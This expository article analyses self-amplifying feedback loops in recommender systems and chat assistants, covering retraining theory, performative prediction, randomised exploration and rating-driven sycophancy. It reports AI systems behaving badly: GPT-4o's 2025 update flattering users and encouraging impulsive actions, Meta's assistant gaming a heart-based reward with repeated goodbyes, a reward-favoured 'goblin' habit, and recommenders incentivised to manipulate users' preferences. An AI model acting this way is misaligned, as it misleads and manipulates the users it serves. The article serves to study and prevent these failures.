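# Techniques for damping self-amplifying feedback in recommenders and chat assistants

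## How a learning system comes to train on its own influence

Operators periodically retrain recommendation feeds, advertising systems and chat assistants on new records of users' clicks, watch time or ratings, which the model in service has already shaped. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early and very small example, in which an advertising system sets its more popular advertisements in larger type. Larger type draws more clicks, the system counts those clicks as popularity, and the type grows again, until an advertisement that was briefly lucky dominates the page permanently. The designers chose clicks as a measure of which advertisements people find useful, but after enough rounds the clicks mostly reflect which advertisements had the largest type.

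Amodei and colleagues classed this feedback as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They considered it mostly a nuisance in simple advertising systems, where engineers notice the fault, replace the system and lose some revenue. They expected it to cause worse problems in systems that have more complicated objectives and act over longer periods.

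In a *feedback loop*, a deployed model affects the data on which its successor trains. *Damping* is any change that weakens the loop or limits its effect. Engineers can randomise some of what people see, or keep a group of people away from the system for comparison. They can also correct the records for the system's own choices, wait for slower measures of success, narrow what the training objective rewards, or mix in data that the current model did not influence. Whether a given method helps depends on how the model's influence entered the data.

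### Selection, influence and incentive

The advertisements in small type lose out through a *selection effect*, in which the system determines which items or answers people see and therefore which ones collect feedback. This can happen even if nobody's taste changes. A video that a platform never shows gathers no watch time, so nothing in the next round's data corrects the low estimate that kept it hidden.

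The loop can also run through *influence on people*, which means that the system changes the tastes, beliefs or make-up of the population whose feedback it learns from. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item moved slightly each time a recommender showed it, one way after a click and the other way without one. Four of the five recommenders they tested quickly narrowed both the items shown and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. The fifth picked items at random and learned nothing, yet the user's interests still drifted slowly towards extremes. That drift follows from how they modelled the user, and they acknowledge that studies of real platforms conflict. One Facebook study they cite found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Still, the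 random recommender shows that a system can influence people without any training pressure to do so.

An audience can also change because some people join and others leave, even if no individual changes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. The recommender's operators may see the result as an improvement in performance.

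A separate issue is the *incentive to influence*, which a recommender has when changing its users would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues suppose that operators score a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score rises whether the recommender gets better at predicting or its users change in a way that makes their clicks easier to predict. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training recommenders for results over a long horizon gives them a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that the users are easier to satisfy.

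Any deployed system can produce selection effects and influence people, whatever its objective. An incentive to do so exists only if the objective rewards the resulting change, and even then training may fail to find the behaviour, because it is too hard to learn or another behaviour earns more reward. Krueger and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can still occur incidentally after the incentive is removed.

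Usage logs seldom show which route is operating. A recommender that keeps updating may get better at predicting users' clicks because it has learned their preferences more accurately, because their tastes have changed on their own, or because it has trained them into habits that suit its objective. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that these explanations are hard to tell apart. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, which is a practical obstacle.

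### The retraining recursion

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a theoretical paper from July, compresses the loop into one line. The example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. It gives prominent places to videos with a high predicted watch time, and prominence itself adds watch time. Suppose that the average watch time of a video comes to αf* + βf, where f is the prediction of the model in service. The operators collect the data, fit a new model by least squares, put it into service and repeat. The next model is then

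f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ).

The function f(t) is the model after t rounds of retraining, and it assigns a prediction to every video. The *stable signal* f* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model; in the example, it might be the quality of the video. The number α > 0 measures how strongly the stable signal affects watch time. The *feedback gain* β measures how much of the model's last prediction returns in the next round's training signal. The operators also choose a number δ ≥ 0, which sets the strength of a penalty. The penalty adds δ times the squared prediction to the training loss, so the best prediction for each video is its average watch time divided by 1 + δ. Engineers normally use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty weakens the feedback loop.

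Retraining leaves the model unchanged at the fixed point αf*/(1 + δ − β). Subtracting this value from both sides of the recursion shows that each round multiplies the model's distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ). The distance shrinks to zero exactly when |β| < 1 + δ. The condition uses the absolute value because feedback can also be negative, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty and the prediction draws drivers to it.

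With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, the fixed point is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) times f*, which is f* itself. These values match Hardt's illustration of a click determined 90% by display ranking and 10% by item quality. An initial error, such as an undeservedly high estimate for one video, shrinks by a tenth each round, so 35% of it remains after ten rounds. Reducing it to 1% takes 44 rounds, or about six weeks for a model retrained daily and eleven years for one retrained quarterly.

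If β rises to 1.2, each round enlarges the error by a fifth. After ten rounds the error is about six times its original size, and the recursion puts no limit on its growth. On a real platform, users' limited viewing time would eventually stop the growth, but by then the early favourites may have filled the front page.

With β still at 1.2, adding a penalty of δ = 0.5 makes the multiplier 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so the error shrinks by a fifth each round and about a tenth of it is left after ten rounds. The penalty also biases the predictions. With α = 0.1, the fixed point is a third of f*, which ranks the videos correctly but puts every prediction a third below the watch time that follows. A platform that only ranks videos can tolerate this bias, but one that sells forecasts of watch time to advertisers has to correct for it.

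This correction requires a value for β. Under these assumptions, successive changes in the model also shrink or grow by the factor β/(1 + δ), so the operators can compute β from three consecutive models. If each change is 0.8 times the one before and δ is 0.5, then β is 1.2. The calculation fails if the signal or the gain drifts between rounds, as presumably happens on most platforms.

### Performative stability

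In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank judges a loan applicant risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is optimal for the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey with the same main title, compare such models to echo chambers, because the data that arrive after deployment never contradict them.

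Economists had already met this problem in forecasting. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described, and that economic forecasting was therefore hopeless. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that there is a forecast that comes true even after publication, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. They left open whether forecasters would find it by the usual method of checking the data and revising.

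Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model when the model's influence on its data is small enough. They measure this influence by the sensitivity ε, which limits how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The condition also depends on the curvature of the training loss, which pulls each new model towards the best fit, and on its smoothness constant, which measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. If ε times the smoothness constant, divided by the curvature, is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most this ratio. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the condition in this form. Perdomo and colleagues also give a toy case where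 the response jumps. The outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To put numbers into their formulas, suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. Retraining settles on a forecast of 62.5%, and the coin then lands heads 62.5% of the time. With a forecast of 66.7%, the coin lands heads only 63.3% of the time, but the squared error is slightly lower because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

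A model can achieve low error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning* and *steering*. It learns by fitting the data that current conditions produce, and it steers by changing the data so that they are easier to fit. Plain retraining involves only learning, since each round takes the data from the last deployment as given. The recursion can therefore describe a selection effect or a passing influence on people, but it includes no incentive to exert influence. An objective that scored a model on the data its own deployment will produce would create that incentive, and it would reward the forecast of 66.7%.

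With α = 0.1, β = 1.2 and no penalty, Hardt's formula has an even stranger stable point, at −0.5 times f*. There, a platform ranks its videos in reverse order of quality and hides the good ones, and the low watch time that results is consistent with the ranking. This point meets the definition of performative stability, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts there, so a real platform is unlikely to end up in this state.

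### Strong feedback

The theorem for small influence does not cover a platform whose display determines most of what people click. Hardt shows that, under positive feedback of any strength, retraining converges to the *direction* of a stable signal, however weak, if the operators either choose a large enough δ or normalise the model. Direction here means the order of the items and the proportions between their predictions, but not the absolute amounts.

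Normalising a model means rescaling it to a fixed overall size after every round. With β = 1.2 and neither rescaling nor a penalty, the predictions grow each round while the contribution αf* stays the same size, so quality counts for less and less and the early errors become a permanent part of the ranking. Rescaling keeps the predictions small enough for quality to keep counting. Hardt measures progress by the angle between the model and the stable signal. Each round multiplies the tangent of half that angle by at most β/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 1.2, at most 45% of the tangent's initial value is left after ten rounds, but with β = 12 the upper bound is 92%. With rescaling, very strong feedback no longer prevents convergence, but it can make convergence too slow to be of much use.

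Items are sure to keep their order only if they all have the same gain. Hardt also covers gains that vary, in which case each item settles at its own multiple of its signal. Suppose a careful documentary has a signal of 0.10 from its quality and a gain of 0.5, while a clip with a loud thumbnail has a signal of 0.06 and a gain of 0.8. Without a penalty they settle at 0.10/0.5 = 0.20 and 0.06/0.2 = 0.30, and the clip ranks first purely because the loop amplifies it more. A penalty of 0.5 restores the documentary to first place, at 0.10 against 0.086.

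The effect of the first model fades even if the stable signal and the gain drift from round to round, as long as the gain stays below 1 + δ by some fixed margin. The proof subtracts one run from another that began with a different model, and the signal cancels because it is the same in both runs at each round. This guarantee does not cover lasting influence on people. If recommendations permanently change tastes, as they do for the simulated user of Jiang and colleagues, different starting models produce different signals, which the subtraction no longer cancels.

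The result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that every item keeps some chance of being observed. Deployment may make a video a thousand times rarer in the data without affecting the proof, because the best prediction for a video depends on what happens when people see it, not on how often they see it. But if the chance falls to zero, no data arrive to correct the estimate. (Hardt's results on language models that train on mixtures of real and generated text also require every relevant context to stay represented.) The second assumption is unlimited data. For a learner that updates on one observation at a time, Hardt needs a stronger condition, roughly that the data never become too thin along any direction in which items differ, so a very small chance of being seen may not be enough in practice.

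The other assumption is that the stable signal is what the designer wants. No theorem can guarantee this, because the definition of a stable signal requires only that the deployed model did not create it.

### An error and its amplification

People liked agreement and praise before chatbots existed. When users rate a chat assistant's answers, that preference is therefore part of the stable signal, the part of the rating that no model caused. There is evidence that it matters for training. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) reports a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people comparing answers for training preferred sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, to correct ones at significant rates.

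An assistant could respond to a user's mistaken business plan with either a blunt correction or praise with a few suggestions. The correction is worth 0.6 to the user in usefulness, while the praise is worth 0.3 in usefulness and 0.5 in pleasure. In the stable signal, praise therefore leads by 0.8 to 0.6, and retraining settles on that ratio for any positive gain below 1. If the gain is zero, so that no trace of the last model returns in the data, retraining reaches the same ratio after a single round.

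In the earlier cases, a low gain eliminated the initial error because fresh data kept correcting it. In this case, the fresh data are the source of the error. Damping stops a loop from enlarging a mistake, but the mistake disappears only if the stable signal counteracts it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same distinction within a single round of training in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study assistants whose developers first train a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to score answers, and then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Their theorem relates the change in sycophancy to a covariance in the starting model. If answers that endorse a user's false belief tend to score higher than answers that correct it, training makes endorsement more common. When the starting model endorses the false belief in 20% of its answers, and the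 reward model always scores an endorsement one unit higher than a correction, their formula gives an endorsement rate of 40% after training at a training pressure of 1 and 65% at a pressure of 2. If the scores don't differ, the rate stays at 20% under any pressure.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify the bias towards agreement, but that the bias originates in the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. This fits the GPT-4o episode of 2025, in which OpenAI traced the assistant's excessive flattery to too much weight on short-term preference signals. As a remedy, they derive a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. In the example, the assistant would still endorse 20% of false beliefs.

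## What differs between a recommendation feed and a chat assistant

In Hardt's recursion, a model scores every video, and its operators refit it at regular intervals by the same method. Recommendation feeds fit this description fairly well. A chat assistant has no fixed list of answers to score, few of its users rate anything, and its developer may change the training method with each release. Some techniques for damping feedback in feeds rely on conditions that an assistant does not meet.

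### One round of each loop

In a feed, a round begins when someone opens the app. The catalogue may contain millions of videos, too many to score one by one, so a fast first stage picks a few hundred candidates. A slower model predicts how likely this user is to click on or finish each candidate, and the feed shows the highest-scoring ones in order. The user looks at ten, watches two and scrolls past the rest. The platform logs which videos it showed, in which positions, and what the user did. The next model trains on those logs and picks the next candidates.

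*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round of assistant training at Meta, whose chatbot gives one answer to each prompt and lets users react with a heart. Meta collected a million of these exchanges, labelled each answer 1 if it received a heart and 0 if not, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. During reinforcement learning, the assistant wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made answers like the best-scoring one more likely. On other prompts, reward models trained on expert annotators' judgements scored the answers for helpfulness and safety. A penalty kept the assistant close to its starting point. Meta then tested the resulting versions on live users. A full release would begin the next round, because users would be rating the new version's answers.

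For about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a reward model predicts how people would react to the assistant's answers, and nobody rates the answers themselves. A feed's ranking model also predicts reactions, but it can only reorder existing videos, and the next day's clicks show where its predictions were wrong. Reinforcement learning can produce answers unlike any that users have rated, and the reward model's errors go uncorrected until people see the result.

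People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so in Meta's experiment, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the version that Meta trained most heavily on hearts, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye turn after turn.

### Five differences that affect damping

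A platform can show the same video to a million people and average their reactions. If it has underestimated the video, it can correct the estimate by showing it to a few thousand more. An assistant's answers seldom recur. If an answer is 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and each token has a probability of 0.8, the chance of generating exactly that answer again is about one in 24 billion billion. The reward model therefore has to learn from features that many answers share, such as a warm tone or a farewell, and the loop can amplify those features. Hardt's requirement that every item keep some chance of being observed is also harder to check for an assistant. A developer can at best check whether each kind of answer still appears, for example whether the assistant still sometimes tells people their business plan will fail.

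A recommendation feed shows many items at once, so a click is a choice among visible alternatives, which the platform can log. A chat assistant usually gives one answer. A user who gets praise for a flawed plan therefore can't prefer the correction the assistant might have written, because they never see it. However, OpenAI collects some side-by-side comparisons when it tests new versions, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

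Ratings are also much rarer than clicks. Users left hearts on about 0.1% of the Meta assistant's messages, so Han and colleagues had to raise the share of hearts to 10% in the reward model's training data. Messages without a heart counted as 0, whether the user disliked the answer, was content with it or never thought of rating it. When they compared versions of the assistant on a million prompts each, one version raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. If feed users clicked on 5% of the videos they saw, a test with a million views per version would measure the same increase to within about 1.2 percentage points.

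The people who do rate are not a random sample. Suppose 5,000 people receive a blunt correction of their business plan and 5,000 receive praise. 60% of those corrected and 50% of those praised find the answer useful. If one in 500 of the people who found the correction useful leaves a thumbs-up, and one in 100 of those who found the praise useful does, the corrections get 6 thumbs-up and the praise gets 25. This bias is part of the stable signal, so lowering the feedback gain does not remove it.

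The two loops also differ in how long each round lasts. A feed may retrain daily, whereas OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. By Hardt's formula without a penalty, five rounds would leave 59% of an initial error at a gain of 0.9 and multiply it by about 2.5 at a gain of 1.2. Rare releases thus slow both amplification and recovery, and they give the developer time to test each version. They also make the gain hard to measure. Operators can compute it from three consecutive models only if each round uses the same method, but OpenAI often combined many minor training changes in a single update.

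Finally, many assistants remember earlier conversations, so one conversation can influence the next without retraining. An assistant that has praised a user's plan may store the plan as a promising project and start from that assumption a week later. A feed does something similar with a viewer's watch history. A technique that only changes the training data will not stop either effect. The evidence about memory and sycophancy is thin. OpenAI has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

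### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. By the weekend, users were complaining about excessive and inappropriate praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, it acknowledged that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

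According to the second post, OpenAI fine-tunes a pre-trained model on good answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behaviour. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

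A small change in weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction at 0.7 and praise at 0.5, while the thumbs-based signal scores the correction at 0.3 and the praise at 0.8. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the correction scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.56. With 30%, the praise scores higher, by 0.59 to 0.58. The reversal happens in a single update and needs no feedback loop. OpenAI has not published its weights.

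The tests before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they worried more about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

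The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. Reward scores and live approval can agree closely. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, none trained directly on hearts, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's average score and the change in hearts from live users. Such a score can predict whether users will approve of an update, but it doesn't measure whether the update deserves their approval.

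By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try updates early, and describe each update's known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI also said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

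Sycophancy appeared here after one update in which OpenAI gave too much weight to a biased signal. Lambert's *Lecture 9* likewise attributes it to the thumbs-based signal overpowering the primary rewards during reinforcement learning. The users who left the ratings were presumably reacting to earlier versions of ChatGPT, so a deployed model did affect its successor's training data. But neither post reports a repeating loop in which sycophantic answers from one version earned ratings that made the next version more sycophantic. OpenAI also called its own diagnosis, including the role of thumbs data, an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that removes only the new reward.

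Some evidence hints at a longer history. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, according to Engadget. The first post also describes thumbs data as an ordinary part of how OpenAI shapes its models, whereas the second calls the reward based on them "additional". Gradual amplification could explain Altman's remark, but so could two updates that independently increased sycophancy. Measurements of sycophancy in successive versions would help distinguish these explanations, but the posts give none.

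OpenAI has since documented a loop that did run across several releases, though not through users' ratings, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. Much of the later growth came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The reward used to train this personality tended to favour answers mentioning goblins or gremlins. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and some model-written answers containing these words entered the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more often than GPT-5.4. Reuse is a plausible cause because OpenAI found many examples in the fine-tuning data, but it did not report training a comparison model without them. GPT-5.5 was already in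 training by the time OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data.

### Ratings as a reward

After the rollback, OpenAI still defended thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, replied that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2025, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*). These positions are compatible, since Lowe objects to learning from praise and OpenAI's example concerns complaints. A developer could in principle keep only the complaints, but they are biased too. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react well to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

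Mowshowitz would use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only to assess models, never to reward them. He quotes Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, who wants no training signal to come from users. Shear argues that a model that learns to cheat on a mathematics test produces a wrong answer that passes, whereas a model trained on users' reactions will learn to manipulate the users. His concern about the incentive to influence users applies to any reward that depends on how people feel about an answer.

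Using ratings only for assessment would remove the direct training pressure, but it would not have been enough in April 2025, when OpenAI released the update largely because users in the A/B test liked it. A developer that repeatedly releases the version with the best ratings is also selecting for approval, although a few choices a year exert far less pressure than thousands of training steps. Mowshowitz also recognises that A/B tests favour sycophancy. He would give the expert testers a veto, so OpenAI would have to persuade them before releasing a model they had doubts about.

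Meta's experiment gives the clearest published figures on how much such a reward reduces helpfulness. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, adding a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A weight of 0.3 raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weights effectively limits the damage, but that habits such as the repeated goodbyes put a hard limit on how far they can optimise for hearts. Their helpfulness scores come from another reward model, so the actual effect on users may differ.

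### What users' feedback can teach a model

Users also give feedback in the conversation itself, when they thank the assistant, rephrase a request or point out a mistake. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this feedback in two public collections: LMSYS, from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, as when users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

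To test whether complaints are useful for training, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite answers that users had complained about, using either the question alone or the question and the complaint. They then trained two older and weaker models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with rewritten answers for each method. With the WildChat data, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, rose from 6.09 to 6.38 without the complaints and to 6.86 with them. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, its score rose from 26.0 to 28.0 without the complaints but fell to 23.4 with them. Mistral also did worse on WildBench with the complaints, scoring 31.8 compared with 51.7 without them.

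They also tried a simpler method, which encouraged answers that drew praise and discouraged those that drew complaints. This is the closest of their experiments to training on thumbs data, and its results were mixed. With WildChat data, Mistral improved on both benchmarks, while Vicuna barely changed on MT-Bench and dropped from 26.0 to 24.3 on WildBench. Some of the noise may have come from the labelling. In the conversations they had fully labelled by hand, the automatic detector found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

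Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful and that the models used as judges overlook the gains. They planted four kinds of error in good answers to 500 difficult prompts, making 2,000 cases. One error removed a condition from a database command, so the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer, with or without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the errors with the explanation and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 80.8% with it and 49.2% without it in the paper's breakdown by level of feedback, but 77.9% and 42.7% in the main text. On 1,000 real complaints, success rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

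A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without being told what the error was. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, the judge picked the successful one in 54.6% of these cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real complaints. It tended to reward changes in style over corrections of content. Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare their rewritten answers, so this bias could explain why the rewrites that used complaints did badly in that comparison.

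The bias may not explain the losses on WildBench. GPT-4 scored those answers and could have made similar mistakes, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models and only expect their finding to carry over to training. Their results on real complaints are also less certain than those on planted errors. A revision made in response to a real complaint counted as successful if a model judged that it had addressed the complaint, but the model's judgments agreed only weakly with human judgments (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They removed complaints that reflected only personal taste, but some of the others may have been mistaken, and giving in to a mistaken complaint is sycophantic.

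The result most relevant to thumbs data comes from a smaller test in which the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong. This raised the repair rate by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen, compared with 9.3 and 31.6 for a full explanation. A real thumbs-down would probably produce a smaller gain, since every answer in the test actually contained an error.

### Paid raters in 2026

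OpenAI now also pays people to judge answers to real users' prompts. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported on the programme from leaked internal documents. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, its hundreds of contractors summarise what the user wanted and rate several possible answers from one to seven, and they are told to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy. This avoids two weaknesses of thumbs data, because contractors rate whatever prompt arrives and can compare several answers to it. The deployed model can still influence the ratings through what users ask it and through the summary of their past conversations that contractors see beside each prompt.

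According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts. So they can mark down a flattering tone more easily than quiet agreement with a false belief. One contractor also complained that the guidelines keep changing and are often contradictory.

In its 2025 posts, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward. The company has since retired GPT-4o and says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*). This self-reported figure does not separate the effect of changes in the use of ratings from the effects of other differences between the two models.

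## Randomized exploration

A platform that always shows its highest-scoring videos collects no new evidence about the others. *Exploration* means choosing some of what people see at random, so that the platform also gets feedback on options the model ranks low. Its opposite, *pure exploitation*, means always picking the option with the best current estimate.

Suppose a documentary and a clip compete for one slot. Visitors click on the documentary 10% of the time and on the clip 6% of the time, but the platform doesn't know these rates. It starts by showing each video 20 times. The documentary gets no clicks, which has a 12% chance of happening, and the clip gets one. Under pure exploitation, the platform now shows the clip to everyone. The clip's estimated click rate changes with each visit, but it can't fall to the documentary's estimate of zero because the clip already has a click, so the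 documentary never appears again. The platform loses about 40 clicks per 1,000 visits for as long as the two videos compete.

### Ways of randomizing

The simplest remedy is uniform random traffic. If the platform fills the slot at random in 5% of visits, for example, the documentary appears in 2.5% of visits. If people click on it at its true rate, it will have 3 clicks in 50 showings after about 1,200 visits, which raises its estimate to 6%, equal to the clip's. Soon afterwards it replaces the clip as the default. From then on, one visitor in 40 sees the clip instead of the better documentary, and the platform gets 99 clicks per 1,000 visits instead of 100.

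At each visit, an *epsilon-greedy* policy picks a random option with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the best estimate. *Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Randomized Trials* (2022) calls this method standard but suboptimal. With ε at 5%, the documentary recovers exactly as it does under uniform random traffic. The practical difference is that a platform that keeps its random traffic separate also has a sample of reactions that its own ranking did not select.

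Both methods explore at a fixed rate, however much the platform already knows. *Thompson sampling* explores more when there is little evidence. For each video, the platform keeps a probability distribution over possible click rates instead of a single estimate. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, this distribution starts out flat between 0 and 1. At each visit, the platform draws one value from each video's distribution, shows the video with the higher value, and updates that video's distribution according to whether the visitor clicked. After the unlucky start, the documentary's distribution has a mean of 4.5% and the clip's has a mean of 9.1%. These distributions are wide enough that the documentary still draws the higher value in 24% of visits, and it recovers much sooner than under 5% random traffic. As evidence builds up, the platform shows the clip less and less. This loses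 fewer clicks, but if tastes later shift towards the clip, the platform may be slow to notice.

Uniform exploration also gives each item few random showings when the catalogue is large. If a service has a million videos and ten million visits a day, and shows one random video in 5% of visits, each video gets a random showing about once every two days, and thirty showings take about two months.

A small amount of random traffic keeps every video observable, but it barely lowers the feedback gain. Data from random showings lacks the display bonus βf in Hardt's recursion. If a share p of each video's data comes from random showings, and the operators pool all their data, the gain falls from β to (1 − p)β. With β = 1.2 and p = 5%, the gain is still 1.14, so early errors keep growing. The random share would have to exceed one sixth to bring the gain below 1. Operators can reduce the gain further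 with the same traffic by giving the random records extra weight, or by training on them alone, which removes the display bonus but discards 95% of the data.

### Closed-loop data against randomized data

Measuring what a ranking model leaves out of its own data requires records that no ranking model selected. Yahoo published such records from 15 days when it chose the news articles on its front page at random. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) used them to simulate a feedback loop in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on one day's random records, then went through the next day's, keeping a record only if the model would have recommended the displayed article to that user and updating the model as they went. The remaining records approximate what the model would have collected if it had chosen the articles itself. They then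 trained and tested new models on those records, and repeated the procedure ten times.

The choice of data affected which model looked better. On random records, the ranking method WARP beat another, BPR, by 0.240 to 0.222 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. On records that BPR had selected, BPR led by 0.852 to 0.839. When the deployed BPR model explored by sampling higher-scoring articles more often, WARP led again, by 0.797 to 0.796. Jadidinejad and colleagues conclude that exploration weakens the closed-loop effect. The evidence for this is slight, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all three comparisons. Results also differed by about 0.01 between the two halves of the experiment for a purely random recommender, even though it has nothing more to explore.

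The gap between the scores on the two kinds of data is much larger. The same methods scored above 0.8 on most of the closed-loop data and below 0.25 on random data, presumably because clicks are easier to predict within the narrow set of articles a model already favoured. Exploration lowered the scores on closed-loop data by between 0.03 and 0.22, which Jadidinejad and colleagues regard as a loss of performance. But exploration also changed the records they tested on, so part of the drop may come from removing an unfair advantage. Their figures are therefore a poor measure of how much exploration harms users.

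### When tastes change with exposure

In the two-video example, the click rates are fixed and more evidence can only help. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, a user's interest in an item rises or falls each time the recommender shows it. They call the user's interests *degenerate* if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Interests degenerate weakly if they keep reaching new extremes but may return in between, and strongly if they move away for good. They prove that if the recommender keeps showing an item for ever, interest in it degenerates under mild conditions. Roughly, it is enough that strong interest always has some chance of growing and weak interest some chance of shrinking. The recommender can then only slow degeneration, unless it stops showing the item.

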